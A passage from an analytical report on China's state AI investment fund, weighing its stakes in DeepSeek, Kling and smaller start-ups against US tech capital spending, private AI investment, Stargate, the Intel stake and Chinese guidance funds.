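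The smaller purchases fit the promise better. Aijie Kexin was founded in August 2023, according to National Business Daily, so it was less than three years old when the fund bought in. If the fund received all of the new shares, it holds about 2.4%. Most of the 16 or so deals in 新浪网's tally are outside the three large developers, so the fund may be doing much of what Zhang described when measured by number of deals. It is not doing so when measured by money, because DeepSeek and Kling account for more than half of the traced spending. That share may be somewhat too high, because the prices of small deals are most often missing.

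Buying into the large developers may still be reasonable, partly because other state investors may take a national fund's investment as a sign that a company is politically acceptable. The state's share of DeepSeek's rounds rose from 2% to 27%, which fits this argument but is weak evidence for it. DeepSeek was raising twice as much money the second time, and China Mobile and the others had commercial reasons to invest.

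The fund also becomes a shareholder. At DeepSeek, this probably lets it see accounts that much larger investors cannot. Grants or subsidies to start-ups would not have given it this access. The benefit is smaller at Kling because Kuaishou already publishes information about the business.

The purchases also look safer than a portfolio of start-ups, though they still carry risk. The redemption right in the Kling deal limits one kind of loss, and the first DeepSeek stake has gained in value. But DeepSeek was raising money partly in case an AI bubble burst, and shares in two listed Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, had fallen sharply, partly because early investors sold when their lock-ups ended.

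The main objection is that these companies did not need the fund's money. Investors wanted more shares than DeepSeek was selling, and it turned some away after reviewing their names. Another investor would almost certainly have supplied the fund's ¥2 billion if the fund had not. This is less clear for Kling, because the fund supplied the last ¥1.4 billion of its round, but Kling had already raised ¥19 billion from Tencent, Alibaba and others and could have managed without the rest.

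It is also odd for patient capital to seek lower risk. At Kling, the fund accepted the same risk as its private co-investors, with the same right to its money back. The large purchases are hard to justify as a way of financing AI companies that would otherwise go unfunded. They make more sense as a way for the state to gain inside access to companies it considers important. If that is the aim, the direct shares in DeepSeek are the fund's most valuable known purchase.

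## How the fund compares with private and US investment in AI

The fund's partners made a single commitment of ¥60.06 billion (about $8.8 billion) for 13 years, an average of about ¥4.6 billion ($680 million) a year. Most of the sums people compare it with are annual, so the yearly average is a fairer comparison than the total, though the fund probably won't spend evenly.

The largest American figures also cover a different kind of spending. They are for capital expenditure (capex), a company's spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, while the fund buys shares. If it buys them from an earlier investor, the company receives nothing. If the shares are new, the company receives cash that it can spend on servers, salaries or rented computing power. Some of that money ends up as capex, so adding investment in AI companies to capex counts part of it twice.

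Converting yuan to dollars also hides differences in local prices. The rating agency Moody's found that data-centre buildings, cooling and related equipment cost much less per megawatt in China than in the US, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* (2026). China has no such price advantage in advanced chips, which export controls make scarce there.

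### Spending by US technology companies

Amazon plans capital spending of $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The whole fund is about 1.2% of their combined total of as much as $740 billion, or four to five days of spending. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware, and the fund would have covered nearly eight days of that.

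These comparisons overstate the fund's investment so far, because they count money it has mostly not spent. Outsiders have traced purchases worth roughly ¥5.4 billion to ¥6.4 billion, which is what the four companies plan to spend in nine to eleven hours of 2026.

The $740 billion, however, uses the top of each company's range and includes capital spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The companies also may not be able to sustain this spending. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning they spent more cash on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in.

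### Private investment in AI companies

Venture capital is closer to what the fund does. The most widely quoted comparison comes from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's HAI institute. It put private investment in AI companies in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the US, about 23 times the $12.4 billion in China.

BMI, a research firm owned by Fitch, has also put US private AI investment at around 23 times China's, according to ChinaTechNews (2026). This is probably the Stanford ratio rather than a separate estimate, because *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (Lee, 2026) attributed the same multiple to Stanford.

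Stanford's figures, from a database run by the data company Quid, cover private financing, such as venture capital and private equity, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. They exclude takeovers, stock-market listings and government-backed money. Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence* lists further gaps in a similar dataset, including debt, grants, and listed companies' own spending on research and data centres. Excluding state money reduces China's total much more than America's, so the ratio overstates the gap in total investment.

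The gap was also much smaller until recently. The growth rates in the Stanford report imply 2024 totals of about $110 billion for the US and $9.4 billion for China, a ratio of under 12 to 1. For 2013 to 2025 as a whole, the ratio is under 6 to 1. A few very large deals account for much of the change. OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round in 2025, and a $13 billion round by Anthropic was larger than China's total for the year.

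Other datasets give different ratios. *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models* (Yap, 2026) cited a Boston Consulting Group finding that Chinese AI start-ups received barely a tenth as much venture funding as American ones between 2023 and 2026. Yap, who runs the Asian business of a financing firm, also reported that all venture investment in the first quarter of 2026 totalled $267 billion in the US and $20 billion in China, or about 13 to 1.

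Stanford's total for China in 2025, $12.4 billion, looks low compared with Chinese data. According to Lee, Chinese AI start-ups raised more than ¥110 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up 185% on a year earlier. That implies they raised about ¥39 billion, or over $5 billion, in the first quarter of 2025 alone. The Chinese count probably includes state investors and smaller deals.

Averaged per year, the fund's commitment is 5.5% of Stanford's figure for Chinese private AI investment in 2025. Its full commitment is about 71% of that figure, but comparing a multi-year total with a single year of investment overstates the fund's size relative to the market.

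### Chinese money

The fund looks even smaller compared with what AI companies in China raised in 2026. They raised more than ¥300 billion in the first half of the year, Yicai reported, citing the start-up database ITjuzi. That is five times the size of the fund. DeepSeek's October round, at ¥105.5 billion, was also larger than the fund.

Some of the ¥300 billion must have come from state-affiliated investors rather than private ones. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed to the Chinese private equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to data from Zerone cited in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). But founders and technology companies can also supply most of a very large sum, as they did in DeepSeek's first round.

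Chinese technology companies' capital spending is even larger. Alibaba spent ¥67.7 billion in the quarter to June 2026, more than the whole fund. Moody's puts Tencent's spending in the same quarter at ¥52.8 billion. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) gives ¥59 billion for Tencent, probably because it defines capital spending differently. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is not listed and publishes less, but Crowdfund Insider cited a Bloomberg report that it planned to spend up to $70 billion in 2026, nearly eight times the size of the fund.

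Rhodium Group expected 13 large Chinese companies, including the state telecoms operators, to make ¥932 billion ($139 billion) of AI capital expenditure in 2026, about double the year before. It estimated that China's build-out was 15–20% the size of the American one. Moody's expected almost the same Chinese total, about $140 billion, compared with more than $785 billion for six US companies.

The fund's closest state counterpart is the national venture capital guidance fund, which the government announced in March 2025 and which is meant to draw in nearly ¥1 trillion. Stanford HAI lists it as a $138 billion state fund, but that figure is the hoped-for total and includes money from local governments and private investors. By December 2025, its three regional funds had together reached at least ¥150 billion. The guidance fund also invests in other new technologies, so even if it reached the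 full ¥1 trillion, not all of it would go to AI.

### US public money and Stargate

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, about the size of the entire Chinese fund. S&P Global (2026) described the deal as part of a shift by governments from giving grants to owning shares.

According to Intel's announcement, the US government paid $20.47 a share with money it had already awarded Intel. About $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and $3.2 billion came from a programme to make secure chips for the military. The government took no board seat or special information rights, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business. The US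 government spent far more on Intel than the AI fund spent on DeepSeek, but it may have less access to Intel's accounts than the fund has to DeepSeek's.

The CHIPS Act set aside $39 billion for manufacturing incentives, more than four times the size of the fund. Big Fund III, at ¥344 billion (about $50 billion), is a better match for the CHIPS Act because both mainly finance chipmaking. But a government doesn't get its grants back, while an investment fund may recover its money by selling its shares.

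US public spending on AI itself is modest. The government awarded about $20.4 billion in AI-related contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Lee compared the Chinese fund with the Brookings Institution's count of $7.2 billion in federal AI contracts up to March 2026, but warned that the two are not directly comparable. A contract buys software or research for the government's own use and gives it no stake in the supplier.

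Stargate is the American project most often mentioned alongside Chinese state plans, partly because its backers announced it at the White House. They announced it on 21 January 2025, four days after the fund was registered. OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX planned to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion in US data centres by 2029. The US government is not financing the project, although MGX has backing from Abu Dhabi's government. The $500 billion figure is nearly 57 times the fund's ¥60 billion, but both were planned amounts, not money already paid.

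The table uses an exchange rate of 6.81 yuan to the dollar. The last column compares the fund's average annual amount with that of the other sum.

| Sum compared | Amount | Period | Whole fund as a share | One year of the fund as a share of one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | Up to $740 billion | 2026 | 1.2% | 0.09% |
| US private investment in AI companies | $285.9 billion | 2025 | 3.1% | 0.2% |
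| Chinese private investment in AI companies | $12.4 billion | 2025 | 71% | 5.5% |
| Funding of Chinese AI companies | Over ¥300 billion | First half of 2026 | 20% | 0.8% |
| AI capex of 13 Chinese companies | ¥932 billion | 2026 | 6.4% | 0.5% |
| Stargate, upper figure | $500 billion | 2025–2029 | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| US government's stake in Intel | $8.9 billion | One purchase | 99% | – |

### Too small to matter, or part of a larger effort

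On these numbers, removing the fund would have little effect on total AI investment, even within China. Some analysts dismiss even far larger Chinese plans as small. In June 2026 Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reported that officials were drafting a plan to spend around ¥2 trillion on data centres over five years, with state companies operating most of them. The fund is about 3% of the size of that plan. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) called the plan's total "peanuts", noting that officials had projected the same amount in January 2025 and that it came to only about $60 billion a year, against $760 billion of US capex in 2026.

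The opposite view is that the fund is one visible part of a much larger state effort. Local governments have their own funds, and state banks lend to AI companies. Some cities offer computing vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting computing power. Moody's also mentioned cheap land, access to green energy, infrastructure subsidies and tax breaks. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* argues that the terms and direction of state funding now disproportionately influence what Chinese AI companies build.

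Both views can be right, since one is about the fund and the other about the state. The size of the state's effort is harder to estimate. The best-known estimate, which Stanford HAI quotes, is that government guidance funds put $912 billion into companies of all kinds between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion into AI companies. The $184 billion is more than the $131.8 billion of private investment that Stanford counted in Chinese AI from 2013 to 2025. The AI fund's whole commitment is less than 5% of the $184 billion.

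The $184 billion estimate depends heavily on what counts as an AI company. It appears to come from the research in Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, which identified over 9,000 AI firms by searching business registrations for AI-related keywords. Chinese companies often register a broad scope of business, so the search can pick up firms that do little AI work. It can also miss chipmakers and data-centre operators that AI depends on. The estimate stops in 2023, before the AI fund existed, and excludes bank loans, tax breaks and cheap land.

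Researchers also disagree about which investors count as part of the state. Rhodium Group's *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away* found that government-led funds supplied 41% of the capital in Chinese investment funds in 2023. Adding investments by state-owned companies raised the share to 78%. The AI fund shows why this classification is difficult, because state banks are behind about a third of its money.

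Estimates of yearly spending vary as well. Bank of America analysts thought capital spending on AI in China might reach ¥700 billion in 2025, according to The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* (2025). Rhodium Group's growth rate implies only about ¥460 billion that year for the 13 companies it covered. Part of the difference may be computing centres that local governments built, which a survey of large companies would miss. Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026) cited the state planning agency's projection of about ¥4 trillion for computing networks between 2026 and 2030. That is twice the amount in the plan Bloomberg reported, and probably covers more kinds of infrastructure and investor.

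The $184 billion is the best available estimate of what guidance funds have invested, but it doesn't cover all state support, and none of these sources gives a convincing total. A total would have to include the value of below-market loans and cheap land, and local governments rarely publish those terms. Even a complete figure could overstate the help that AI companies receive, because some of the spending may be of little use to them. Radar Digital reported that the Communist Party journal Study Times had criticised local governments for building computing centres without checking demand, some of them with chips too weak for large language models. At the end of June 2026, only 71.4% of the racks in China's computing centres were occupied.
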